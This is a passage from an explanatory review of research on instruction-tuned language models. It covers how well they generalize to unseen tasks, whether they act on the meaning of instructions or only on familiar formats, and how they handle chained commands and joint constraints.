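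Varied prompts seemed to help T0. Increasing the average number of prompts per dataset from 1 to 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets, whereas extra templates had barely helped FLAN. But FLAN's less varied prompts can't fully explain why its small models got worse. When Longpre and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on the original FLAN data, it scored 41.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. This makes the base model a likelier cause, although MMLU differs from the tasks on which FLAN's small models failed.

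Even smaller models can gain. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tuned T5-large (roughly 770 million parameters) on 757 tasks. On unseen tasks, it scored 48.0 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answers, while an untuned T5 model with 11 billion parameters scored 30.2.

Models may need a minimum size or amount of training text before instruction tuning helps them with unseen tasks. *CLASS-IT* (2025) instruction-tuned very small models that had trained on relatively little text. The tuning helped somewhat when the models were then fine-tuned on a specific task, but it did not help as much on zero-shot tests. However, those tests covered grammar and basic facts, not how well the models followed instructions.

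### Super-NaturalInstructions and the larger collections

Super-NaturalInstructions tested models on a much broader range of unseen tasks. Its 88 contributors assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Wang and colleagues reserved 12 types for testing, which gave 119 English tasks and 35 in other languages. They also removed any training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 English tasks for training.

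The Tk-Instruct model's prompts gave more guidance than those in FLAN's zero-shot tests. Each contained a definition of the task, 57 words long on average, and two worked examples. The table shows every model's ROUGE-L score on the unseen English tasks with this information in the prompt.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Copying the answer from one of the examples | 28.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, untuned | 30.2 |
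| T0, 11 billion parameters | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, untuned | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion parameters | 62.0 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the test tasks | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct scored almost 32 points higher than untuned T5, the same kind of base model, which did little better than copying an answer. This is strong evidence that tuning can carry over to new tasks. Human raters judged Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference answers in 77% of cases. In languages other than English, a multilingual version scored 66.1, against 51.3 for GPT-3 and 50.3 for copying.

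T0's score shows how narrow this generalization can be. T0 had done well on unseen tasks with its own style of prompt, but here it barely beat its base model. Wang and colleagues suspect that their long definitions and examples differed too much from T0's training prompts. Prompt format also affects the comparison with InstructGPT. Tk-Instruct had trained on this exact format, so the result can't show which training method is better.

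Tests on a 3-billion-parameter version measured how much each part of the prompt contributed. Models trained and tested with the same information scored 45.0 with a definition alone, 52.4 with one example added and 54.3 with two. A model trained with only a task identifier scored 33.3 when tested with definitions. This result agrees with FLAN's ablation on instructions, although these tests used a different base model and far more tasks.

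Performance rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the number of training tasks or the size of the model. T5-large trained on 757 tasks did about as well as a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128, so adding tasks could partly make up for having fewer parameters. Performance stopped improving beyond 64 examples per task.

Flan-PaLM scaled up both model size, to as many as 540 billion parameters, and training tasks, using the whole Flan 2022 collection. Longpre and colleagues found a steady rise in held-out exam scores for the smaller Flan-T5 models, which matches the pattern in Super-NaturalInstructions.

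The Flan 2022 tests were held out in a weaker sense than FLAN's. The Flan 2022 collection omitted MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard but included other multiple-choice questions, whereas FLAN excluded the whole kind of task being tested. Training on more tasks also did not always help. On zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard, a T5 model tuned on the original FLAN data scored 28.1%, slightly above the 26.2% of one tuned on the much larger Flan 2022 collection.

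### Variety versus number of examples

In real datasets, adding tasks usually also adds examples, new subjects and new formats. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) separated these effects with an artificial exercise. Each instruction was a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. Given "mississippi" and the rule "replace *iss* with *art*", the correct output is "martissippi".

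In one experiment, researchers trained small models from scratch on a million examples each, varying the number of rules, then tested them on new rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, even with thousands of examples of each rule, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The ability to generalise appeared abruptly at around 400 rules.

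The training rules also had to be of different kinds. In one test, every training rule involved strings with a restricted pattern, such as repeated letters. The models handled new rules with the same pattern but scored zero on rules with less restricted strings. Models trained on three types of pattern together generalised to unrestricted strings. When a few rules supplied most of the examples, performance fell sharply for models trained on 1,000 rules but changed little for those trained on 10,000 or more.

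Experiments with pretrained models gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters through the alphabet. When trained on too few distinct instructions, the model gave correct answers only when there was nothing to replace. In a follow-up, *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained Mistral-7B to apply algebraic rules. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, training on more rules improved performance on unseen rules.

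The follow-up also found that adding some unrelated rules to the training data helped models handle more complex cases of a chosen set of rules, but devoting too much of the fixed budget to the unrelated rules lowered accuracy. A developer who needs a specialist model may therefore want less variety in the training data than one who needs a general assistant.

These experiments show cause clearly, but the threshold of a few hundred instructions probably doesn't transfer to ordinary language. Each new replacement rule is another case of the same operation, whereas FLAN had to move between different kinds of task, such as from translation to inference. Experiments on natural-language tasks also suggest that more varied training tasks help. *The CoT Collection* (2023) further tuned Flan-T5 on worked reasoning and found that 10,000 examples spread over 1,060 tasks gave better results on BIG-Bench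 Hard than 180,000 examples from nine tasks.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Training on varied tasks might help by teaching a general skill of following instructions, or by making the training data more likely to include something close to the test. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, examined this by repeating FLAN's method on newer base models with 37 of its tasks. Their Llama-2 13B model did best on tasks related to its training data and worst on those outside all the training clusters, such as school mathematics.

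They then kept two inference datasets as the test targets and varied the tuning data. Models trained on the target dataset itself, a different inference dataset, other language-understanding tasks, or only text-generation tasks. Scores tended to be higher when the training data was closer to the target. The trend was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were only two targets.

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found similarly partial transfer in classification. Training on a neighbouring task gave 75% of the improvement of direct training.

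Bigoulaeva and colleagues also claim more broadly that tuning extends what a base model can do but does not give it fundamentally new abilities. Across the models they tested, the tuned version's zero-shot scores correlated with the base model's few-shot scores. On the BIG-bench tasks, which were furthest from the tuning data, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models couldn't solve when given examples.

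The correlation is weak support for that claim, because a task that is hard for one version of a model will often be hard for the other. The BIG-bench result is more direct evidence, but it covers only six tasks and fairly small models. FLAN's ANLI scores also show that a tuned model can clearly beat its base model's few-shot score on a held-out kind of task. The evidence fits the more modest conclusion that tuning makes existing abilities easier to use and can strengthen them, especially when the training tasks are close to the new one.

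Tests on mathematics show that the benefit can shrink when the base model is already strong. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. On Math-500, a set of competition-style problems, tuning raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 29.0% to 67.2%, but large base models often matched or beat their tuned versions. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Allowing 20 attempts tests whether a model can reach a correct answer at all, but doesn't show how reliably it does so, which matters more to someone who asks once.

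The advantage was more consistent on a less familiar kind of test. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of real-world statistical distributions. On the more complex tasks, 94 in total, the tuned version equalled or beat the base version in every model family, and it scored above zero on several tasks where the base version scored zero. Performance was still poor overall, and tuning made a few tasks worse for DeepSeek and Gemma 3. Some of the tuned models had also received RLHF, so the gains can't be credited to supervised instruction tuning alone.

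## Do tuned models act on the meaning of an instruction?

FLAN did better on unseen tasks when its tuning data contained instructions than when it contained bare inputs, so the instruction text helps. One explanation is that tuning teaches a model to use the instruction's meaning, so a model asked whether a statement follows from a passage judges whether it does. The other explanation is that tuning teaches the model to answer rather than continue the text, and to answer in the expected form, such as one of the listed labels. Such a model could often guess the task from the input. For example, two sentences followed by "yes or no" usually call for a judgement about how the sentences relate, however the instruction is worded.

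The two explanations predict different results when researchers change an instruction.

| Change to the instruction | If the model uses the meaning | If it has learned formats and the habit of answering |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning | Same answers | Worse answers if the wording looks unlike the training prompts |
| Meaning removed | Much worse answers, unless the input or examples reveal the task | Little change, as long as the answer format is clear |
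| Misleading: asks for a different task | The model does the different task and scores badly on the original one | The model carries on with the original task |

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested these predictions on natural language inference. They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds:

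- **Instructive:** "Are we justified in saying that" the second text is true?
- **Moderately misleading:** a request for a related task, such as judging whether the second text paraphrases the first.
- **Extremely misleading:** a request for an unrelated task, such as judging whether the first text is sports news.
- **Irrelevant:** a remark about overboiling bonito flakes, placed between the two texts.
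- **Empty:** the two texts with nothing added.

The models included GPT-3, untuned T5 and several versions of T0, whose tuning data contained no inference tasks. In most tests the models also received 4 to 256 labelled examples, and with these every model learned as fast from irrelevant templates as from instructive ones. Most did much worse with empty templates. When templates were misleading, some models did worse if the template described a related task, and others if it described an unrelated one.

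Labelled examples reveal the task by themselves, so even a model that understood the instruction perfectly might gain little from it. The zero-shot tests are more informative, though only the T0 models scored well above chance in them. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading templates as with instructive ones. The 11-billion-parameter version did better with instructive templates than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones, but no better than with moderately misleading ones. T0++, which is the same size but was tuned on more datasets, did better with instructive templates than with any other kind.

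T0++ scored 78% on inference when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same score it got with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so if it had judged grammar, it would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

The choice of answer words mattered more than the template. When Webson and Pavlick trained ALBERT, a small language model, on 32 examples, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered its median accuracy by 22.2 points. T0 learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as the answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog" as the answers. The models were therefore sensitive to the meaning of the answer words rather than the instruction.

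### What people do with the same prompts

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by giving similar prompts to online workers. Each person saw one test item first, without feedback, so that practice could not reveal the task. The team collected 597 responses and excluded 93 people, mostly because they had finished too quickly.

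The new study also improved the misleading condition by using only items where the stated task and the inference task had different answers. In the earlier study, the same answer was sometimes correct for both. One new item gave the terms for male and female rabbits, then asked whether the passage shared many words with "A Female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is yes, but the statement doesn't follow from the passage, so the correct answer to the inference task is no.

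People ignored irrelevant text and did the inference task anyway. When a complaint about Middle English inflections was placed between the sentences, they scored 79%, while T0++ and Flan-T5 both scored 83%. Webson and Pavlick had found it hard to imagine a person scoring even 72% with that prompt. So good performance with irrelevant instructions is poor evidence that a model fails to understand them.

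When instructions were misleading, people generally did what the prompt asked, while T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do inference regardless. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people scored 0 on inference, as they should have, while T0++ scored 100% and Flan-T5 60%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 showed the same tendency less strongly. GPT-4 behaved more like people overall, but its results varied widely between prompts, and it also scored 100% on inference with the same-meaning prompt.

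This is the clearest evidence that early tuned models could disregard a request, but it is narrow. There were only five examples for each misleading instruction, and inference was the only underlying task. Webson and colleagues acknowledge that inference may be an unusually natural default when someone sees two sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no".

### Removing the meaning during training

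Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions during both tuning and testing, using Super-NaturalInstructions and a 770-million-parameter T5 model. They reduced the task definition in each prompt to a list of permitted labels for classification tasks and deleted it for text-generation tasks. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models given the full definitions.

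However, the prompts in this experiment still included two worked examples, from which a model can infer that it should, say, summarise a passage. The result shows that definitions added little once examples were present, but not that the model ignored what the task was.

In a second experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but gave the worked examples wrong answers in the right format. With up to 50 training items per task, this made almost no difference to performance on correct prompts. With 200, models trained on correct examples did slightly better. But when they put wrong examples in the *test* prompts, every model did worse, including the one trained on wrong examples, so the models did use the content of examples, even if tuning hadn't taught them to.

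Kung and Peng also compared tuned models with random guessing among the permitted labels. Tuning on one item per task raised the share of answers that were valid labels from 27% to 97%, and accuracy on unseen classification tasks from 12.78% to 43%. Random guessing scored 42.6%, so nearly all of the apparent gain at that stage came from learning to output a label. Tuning on 200 items per task added something beyond format, raising accuracy to 52%.

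Format also helps explain T0's poor score on Super-NaturalInstructions. T0 output a valid label only 65% of the time and scored 34.0% on classification, below random guessing. Its score rose to 51.3% when Kung and Peng restricted its output to valid labels, so T0 was better at the tasks than its original score suggested.

The results were less one-sided for larger models and more varied data. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on the same collection, reducing the definitions lowered scores by about 3 points on both classification and text generation. Alpaca, which had trained on varied instructions but not on this collection, lost 3.4 points on classification and 9.6 on text generation. This suggests Alpaca was using the definitions, especially in text generation, where no list of labels could replace them.

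### New wordings

Users rarely give nonsensical instructions, but they do word requests in their own way. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) had 36 graduate students in natural language processing write 319 instructions for more than 80 tasks from MMLU and BIG-bench. They compared how models scored with these instructions and with suitable ones from each model's own tuning data. The table gives average scores across the two benchmarks.

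| Model | Instructions seen in tuning | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion parameters | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 44.1 | 38.5 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion parameters | 49.1 | 43.9 |

The average drop in the table is 3.8 points, although the paper's text gives it as more than five. The drop varied widely between tasks. On MMLU, most models lost less than one point, probably because instructions for multiple-choice exams are similar. On BIG-bench tasks with several categories, the smaller Alpaca's score fell from 32.1 to 16.4. Scores also varied more from one instruction to another. On BIG-bench question answering, the standard deviation for the larger Flan-T5 rose from 1.8 to 8.5 points.

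In a further test on seven BIG-bench datasets, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the *wrong* task than with a new instruction for the right one. Both instructions asked for the same form of answer, such as a choice between categories. This result fits the idea that familiar phrases mainly prompt the model to produce a certain kind of answer, and it is hard to explain if the model relies mainly on meaning.

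The phrasing of a task can affect a model's performance even when the question is the same. In *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested models on identifying how two names in a sentence are related, for example whether a person works for an organisation. They posed each item either as this task, which the models had not been tuned on, or as a multiple-choice question, a familiar format. Across six tuned models and four datasets, scores were lower on the unfamiliar version in 18 of 24 cases. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 fell from 66.8 to 49.8 on one dataset but only from 51.5 to 51.3 on another.

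Familiarity may not explain all of this. The multiple-choice version spelled out each option as a sentence, while the other version used codes such as "per:employee_of". Sentences might be easier than codes even for a model that had never seen either format.

### How little tuning needs to teach

If tuning mostly teaches a way of answering, a small amount of it should have a large effect. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online forums and how-to sites and wrote or selected the rest, aiming for varied requests and consistently good answers. They asked people to compare the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts.

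People tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. They judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues also judged 80% of its answers acceptable on a small sample of 20 requests unlike anything in the training data.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. Experiments on a smaller model were consistent with this. Better answers and more varied prompts in the training data improved its responses, but adding more examples of the same kind made little difference.

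Human preferences are a limited test of the hypothesis, because people may reward good style even when the content is weak. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-tuned models did far better on school mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. Learning a general conversational style is therefore not enough for a model to perform at its best. However, the task examples may have brought out an existing ability that the LIMA examples left unused, rather than created a new one.

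Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed even more from the training data by deleting LIMA's instructions and tuning Llama-2 7B on the answers alone. They call this response tuning. Ordinary instruction tuning raises p(answer | instruction), while response tuning raises only p(answer | empty prompt), so it provides no information about which answer belongs to which request.

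An automatic judge then compared the model's answers with those of a normally tuned version. The response-tuned model won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, and the base model won 2.4%. Some of LIMA's answers begin by restating the request, which could have revealed the missing instruction, but removing most of these restatements made little difference in a test on another model.

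For example, suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe, and a base model has a 99% chance of continuing with more requests, a 0.8% chance of writing a tiramisu recipe and a 0.2% chance of writing a cake recipe. The model is already four times as likely to write the right recipe as the wrong one, but it rarely writes either. If training on answers alone makes every recipe 1,000 times as likely relative to a list of requests, the chances become about 9% for more requests, 73% for tiramisu and 18% for cake. The model now usually answers correctly, although training taught it nothing about tiramisu or about matching recipes to requests.

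Hewitt and colleagues found that base models usually give a higher probability to an instruction's own answer than to an answer taken from another instruction. Base Llama-2 7B did so in 80.4% of cases and the instruction-tuned version in 77.4%.

Tuning on a single narrow task also worked to some extent. The table shows how often these models beat the same base model tuned on LIMA.

| Tuning data | Llama-2 7B | OLMo 7B |
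|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model tuned on poems usually wrote ordinary prose when asked a factual question. Only the chess models stayed with their training task, producing chess moves for almost any request.

The team also got the base model to follow instructions to some extent without changing its weights, by multiplying its next-token probabilities by those from a hand-written set of rules. The rules made the model increasingly likely to stop as its answer got longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. With these rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons, although many of its answers were merely coherent.

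Pretraining data that already includes instructions could explain these results. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2, but they got similar results when they repeated the main tests on OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included such data. Ordinary web text still contains many questions with answers, so OLMo could also have learned to connect instructions with responses during pretraining.

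The experiments suggest that tuning can teach mainly format while the tuned model still uses the meaning of a request, if the base model already links requests to suitable answers. Kung and Peng similarly note that their tests do not measure understanding acquired in pretraining. The response-tuned model's performance would be hard to explain if it ignored its instructions, because the judge's prompts asked for many different things. But models with narrower tuning won less than a third of comparisons, so a good set of instructions and answers still improves the result considerably.

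### When labels change their meaning

Tuning may also change how a model weighs the ordinary meanings of words against information in the prompt. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested this with few-shot prompts whose labels conflicted with their usual meanings. In a sentiment task, for instance, they labelled every positive example review "negative" and every negative one "positive". They scored answers by the ordinary meanings, so a model that followed the swapped labels would score well below 50%.

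Larger base models were better at adopting the reversed labels. PaLM scored as low as 31%. Its tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below 50% at any size, so it did not adopt them. Both models had the same pretraining, so instruction tuning is the likely cause of the difference.

In a second test, the team replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", so a model could learn the pattern only from the examples. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. Tuning had therefore improved learning from examples, but it had also made the model harder to steer away from a word's usual meaning. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that this second effect was larger.

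Flipped labels are an imperfect test of instruction following, because the model isn't told that the labels have changed, and a sensible reader might take them for mistakes. Also, not all tuned models ignore the flipped labels. Scored against the normal labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when the labels in the examples were flipped, so it mostly followed the examples.

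FLAN-style data gives a model little reason to learn a label's meaning from examples, since the instruction and the label words already define the task. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) further tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 classification datasets, with no instructions and with labels replaced by arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. The model could work out the task only from the examples in the prompt.

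They tested the models on 11 other datasets, with four examples per label. Random guessing would score 42.4%. Each cell shows accuracy before and after symbol tuning.

| Flan-PaLM size | Instructions and normal labels | Instructions and arbitrary labels | Arbitrary labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
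| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Before symbol tuning, the smallest model did no better than guessing when it had a clear instruction but arbitrary labels. Symbol tuning raised its score by almost 16 points in that setting but lowered it by about 6 with normal prompts. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge. The two larger models improved in every setting.

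Symbol tuning also improved performance with flipped labels by 26.5 to 34 points, although the training included no flipped labels. This brought Flan-PaLM back to about the level of untuned PaLM or slightly higher, but on average it still did not follow flipped labels significantly more often than chance. Instruction tuning had thus weakened the ability to follow flipped labels partly because of the examples it used, and a fairly short period of different training could reverse much of the decline.

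### Larger models, varied data and consistency training

The evidence is mixed on whether the early failures occurred because the models were too small. The GPT-4 results support this explanation, but the model's developer has not disclosed how it was trained, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of other differences. Among Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues found no sign that the performance gap between familiar and new wordings shrank with size. Flan-PaLM still had trouble with flipped labels at 540 billion parameters.

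There is better evidence that more varied tuning data helps models act on an instruction's meaning. T0++ was more sensitive to the meaning of instructions than a T0 model of the same size tuned on fewer datasets. Alpaca's varied instructions may also explain why it relied on task definitions when generating text. But Alpaca's performance fell more than the other models' when Sun and colleagues reworded its instructions, with the biggest drops on classification tasks, so variety in one kind of request doesn't necessarily help with another.

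Developers can also train for consistency directly. Sun and colleagues added a short sequence of trainable vectors to the model's input and adjusted them so that instructions with the same meaning produced similar internal representations. This consistently improved performance on new wordings. A model that ignored every instruction would respond identically to all wordings, so the training must also preserve differences between requests.

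### Models in 2026

Newer models handle simple requests much more reliably, but they still make occasional mistakes when a question is repeated or slightly changed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

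Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The related versions can also change the question itself, so failing one doesn't always mean that a model misread a paraphrase. The test is also deliberately hard, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong.

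Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so most of the remaining errors had little to do with instructions. The other 27% came from all the non-visual categories combined, including some text categories that resemble the older experiments. One of these requires models to manipulate symbols by rule while ignoring their meaning, and another sets constraints that go against a model's natural response.

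Results for paraphrased requests depend on what is being asked. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared models with people on questions about values. Eight of nine models gave the same answer to every paraphrase, while people did so about 85% of the time. But in *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to invent alien creatures, five wordings of the same prompt produced different scores and partly different rankings of the models. Wording has more room to affect the answer when a request is open-ended, because small differences in phrasing may reasonably suggest different things to write.

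Most current models have also had reward-based training, so their better results cannot show how much of the improvement over T0 and Flan-T5 came from instruction tuning.

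## Can they carry out combinations of commands they have only seen singly?

FLAN's training examples contained one command each, but people often ask for several things at once. They combine commands in two main ways:

- **Chained commands.** "Summarise this article, then translate the summary into French." The output of the first step is the input of the second.
- **Joint constraints.** "Write a picnic invitation that rhymes, has fewer than 60 words, names the park, mentions the dog and ends with a question." One answer must meet all five conditions.

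Developers can't train a model on every combination. A set of 100 commands gives 10,000 ordered pairs and a million chains of three, though many make no sense. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) therefore describes the aim as learning basic skills from simple tasks, then learning to combine them from a few composed examples.

Following several commands at once is also harder than following each one alone. If a model meets each of the five conditions 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all five only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the failures are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 50%, when no answer fails more than one condition, to 90%, when the same answers fail all five. Conditions can also conflict, as when a tight word limit makes it harder to fit in the park, the dog and the question.

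A similar calculation applies to chained commands, where an early mistake also gives later steps faulty input, as when a model accurately translates its own incorrect summary.

### Supervised tuning on chains

In *Chain-of-Instructions*, Hayati, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested how well models tuned on single commands carry out chains, and how much it helps to add chains to the tuning data. They define a chain as a series of instructions I₁ to Iₖ in which each output becomes the next input. For an input X, the outputs are:

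**Y₁ = I₁(X), Y₂ = I₂(Y₁), and so on up to Yₖ = Iₖ(Yₖ₋₁)**

A short request can involve several steps. For example, a model can produce a blog-style title in French by writing a title, changing its style and then translating it.

The team built its data from the 1,341 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks with English inputs. It first used GPT-3.5 to shorten the instructions from an average of 62 words to 14. It then ruled out unworkable pairs of instructions, mainly by allowing classification tasks only as the last step, since a label such as "spam" leaves nothing to summarise. For the remaining pairs, the team used GPT-3.5 to check whether the second instruction suited the first output and, if so, to write the second answer. In the first round, 1,115 of 3,024 candidate pairs passed. The team made three-step chains by joining pairs that shared a middle step. The final training data held 13,410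 single commands, 2,933 two-step chains and 2,187 three-step chains.

Hayati and colleagues tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and Mistral-7B-Instruct, that had already received some instruction tuning. The table shows Mistral's ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with the reference answers.

| Further tuning | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 23.7 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
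| Single commands | 39.7 | 29.6 | 19.2 | 15.2 |
| Single commands and two-step chains | 70.8 | 59.8 | 47.4 | 37.0 |
| Single commands, two-step and three-step chains | 45.2 | 61.6 | 55.2 | 46.4 |

Tuning on single commands helped with short chains but not with longer ones. Adding two-step chains to the training data raised the two-step score from 39.7 to 70.8, and the model also did much better on chains longer than any it had trained on. Alpaca showed the same pattern, with its two-step score rising from 32.3 to 67.5. Oddly, three-step chains lowered Mistral's two-step score to 45.2, while Alpaca's barely changed.

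These scores probably overstate how much better the models became at combining commands. The reference answers contain the output of every step, with labels such as "Task 2 output", and only the models tuned on chains had learned this layout. In a control experiment, the team tuned Mistral on the same single commands and two-step chains, but replaced each second answer with an unrelated one from another example. The model still scored 53.5 on two-step chains. So about 14 of the 31 points gained from adding chains did not depend on correct second answers, and could have come from learning the layout.

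ROUGE-L can also give a high score to an incomplete answer. In one test item, the model had to paraphrase a sentence about churches in Stevenage and then judge whether the paraphrase was properly punctuated. Alpaca tuned on single commands gave a paraphrase but no judgement. It still scored 75 because the paraphrase made up most of the reference text.

On the same item, all four versions of Alpaca tuned on chains reproduced the reference paraphrase word for word, including its change of "banner" to "slogan". This would be a surprising coincidence unless the paraphrase had also appeared in the training chains. The team drew its chains from at most three tasks per category, so the same first step could have appeared in training with one ending and in the test with another. Such overlap would help explain why Mistral scored 90.5 on the first step of two-step chains but only 49.2 on the second.

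Many of the chains were also faulty. When the team checked 100 examples of each length, only 75% of the two-step chains and 59% of the three-step chains were valid combinations. GPT-3.5 wrote the later answers in both the training and test data, so a tuned model could score higher by imitating GPT-3.5's answers to requests that made little sense.

Preference tests give some independent support. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, chose the answers of Mistral tuned on chains over those of Mistral tuned on single commands in 71% of two-step cases and 60% of three-step cases. Eight computer science students also preferred the chain-tuned models' answers on every test set they rated.

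The wording of a chain had a large effect on scores. Most instructions in the data mark each step with "and then". When the team condensed the test instructions into one short sentence, such as a request for a blog-style title, Mistral's two-step score fell from 70.8 to 53.5. Tuning on condensed instructions largely solved this, with one version scoring 66.2. The model tuned on the original instructions could evidently carry out many of these chains but did not always identify the steps in condensed wording. This matters because people rarely list the steps of a request.

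Hayati and colleagues also tested summarising and translating together, using 300 how-to articles for each language pair. Their tuning data included translation from English into Punjabi, German and Catalan, but not into French. When asked to summarise English articles and translate the summaries into French, untuned Mistral produced a usable French summary for 212 of the 300 articles. Mistral tuned on single commands and two-step chains did so for 295. Overlap with the reference summaries rose from 7.5 to 10.9, which is still low.

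In the Spanish-to-English task, the tuned Mistral produced 290 usable English summaries, compared with 300 for the untuned model, though its summaries had slightly higher overlap scores. The main change was that it wrote the intermediate Spanish summary 290 times, compared with once for the untuned model. That helps little if a user wants only the English summary. Alpaca's usable English summaries fell from 240 to 150 after tuning. Tuning on chains can therefore help a model translate its own summary, but not reliably, and this test did not include models tuned only on single commands.

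### Supervised tuning on joint constraints

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) studied joint constraints in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, using an existing test called Skill-Mix. The prompt names a topic and several language skills, such as a metaphor or a particular kind of reasoning, and the model must write a short text that shows all of them. The text must have fewer sentences than there are skills, so at least one sentence must show more than one skill. To get full marks, the text must also stay on topic and make sense.

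The test covers 101 skills. The team made combined training examples from 53 literary and rhetorical skills and excluded the other 48, including logic and common sense, from those combinations. GPT-4 wrote and graded the training texts, and the team kept only those with full marks. This left 4,077 texts showing one skill, 6,277 showing two and 3,603 showing three.

The single-skill texts covered all 101 skills, including the 48 that Zhao and colleagues call "held-out". The models had therefore seen each held-out skill alone during tuning but never in combination, so the experiment closely fits this section's question. The table shows how often LLaMA-2-13B-Chat got full marks with the held-out skills.

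| Skills per training text | One skill | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills | Five skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One, two or three | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

The second row shows that practising skills one at a time was not enough. After this tuning, the model showed a single skill correctly 87% of the time. If three skills were independent, it would have shown all three about 66% of the time, but it did so only 5% of the time. Fitting three skills into two sentences is evidently a separate ability. Training on combinations of other skills raised the score to 37%. Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 8% to 49% on the same test.

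Examples with more skills were also more useful. Training on about 8,000 texts, including 2,000 with three skills, gave better results on every combination size from two to five than training on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills. Results were similar with Claude 3 Opus as the grader, so GPT-4 favoring its own style does not explain the gains.

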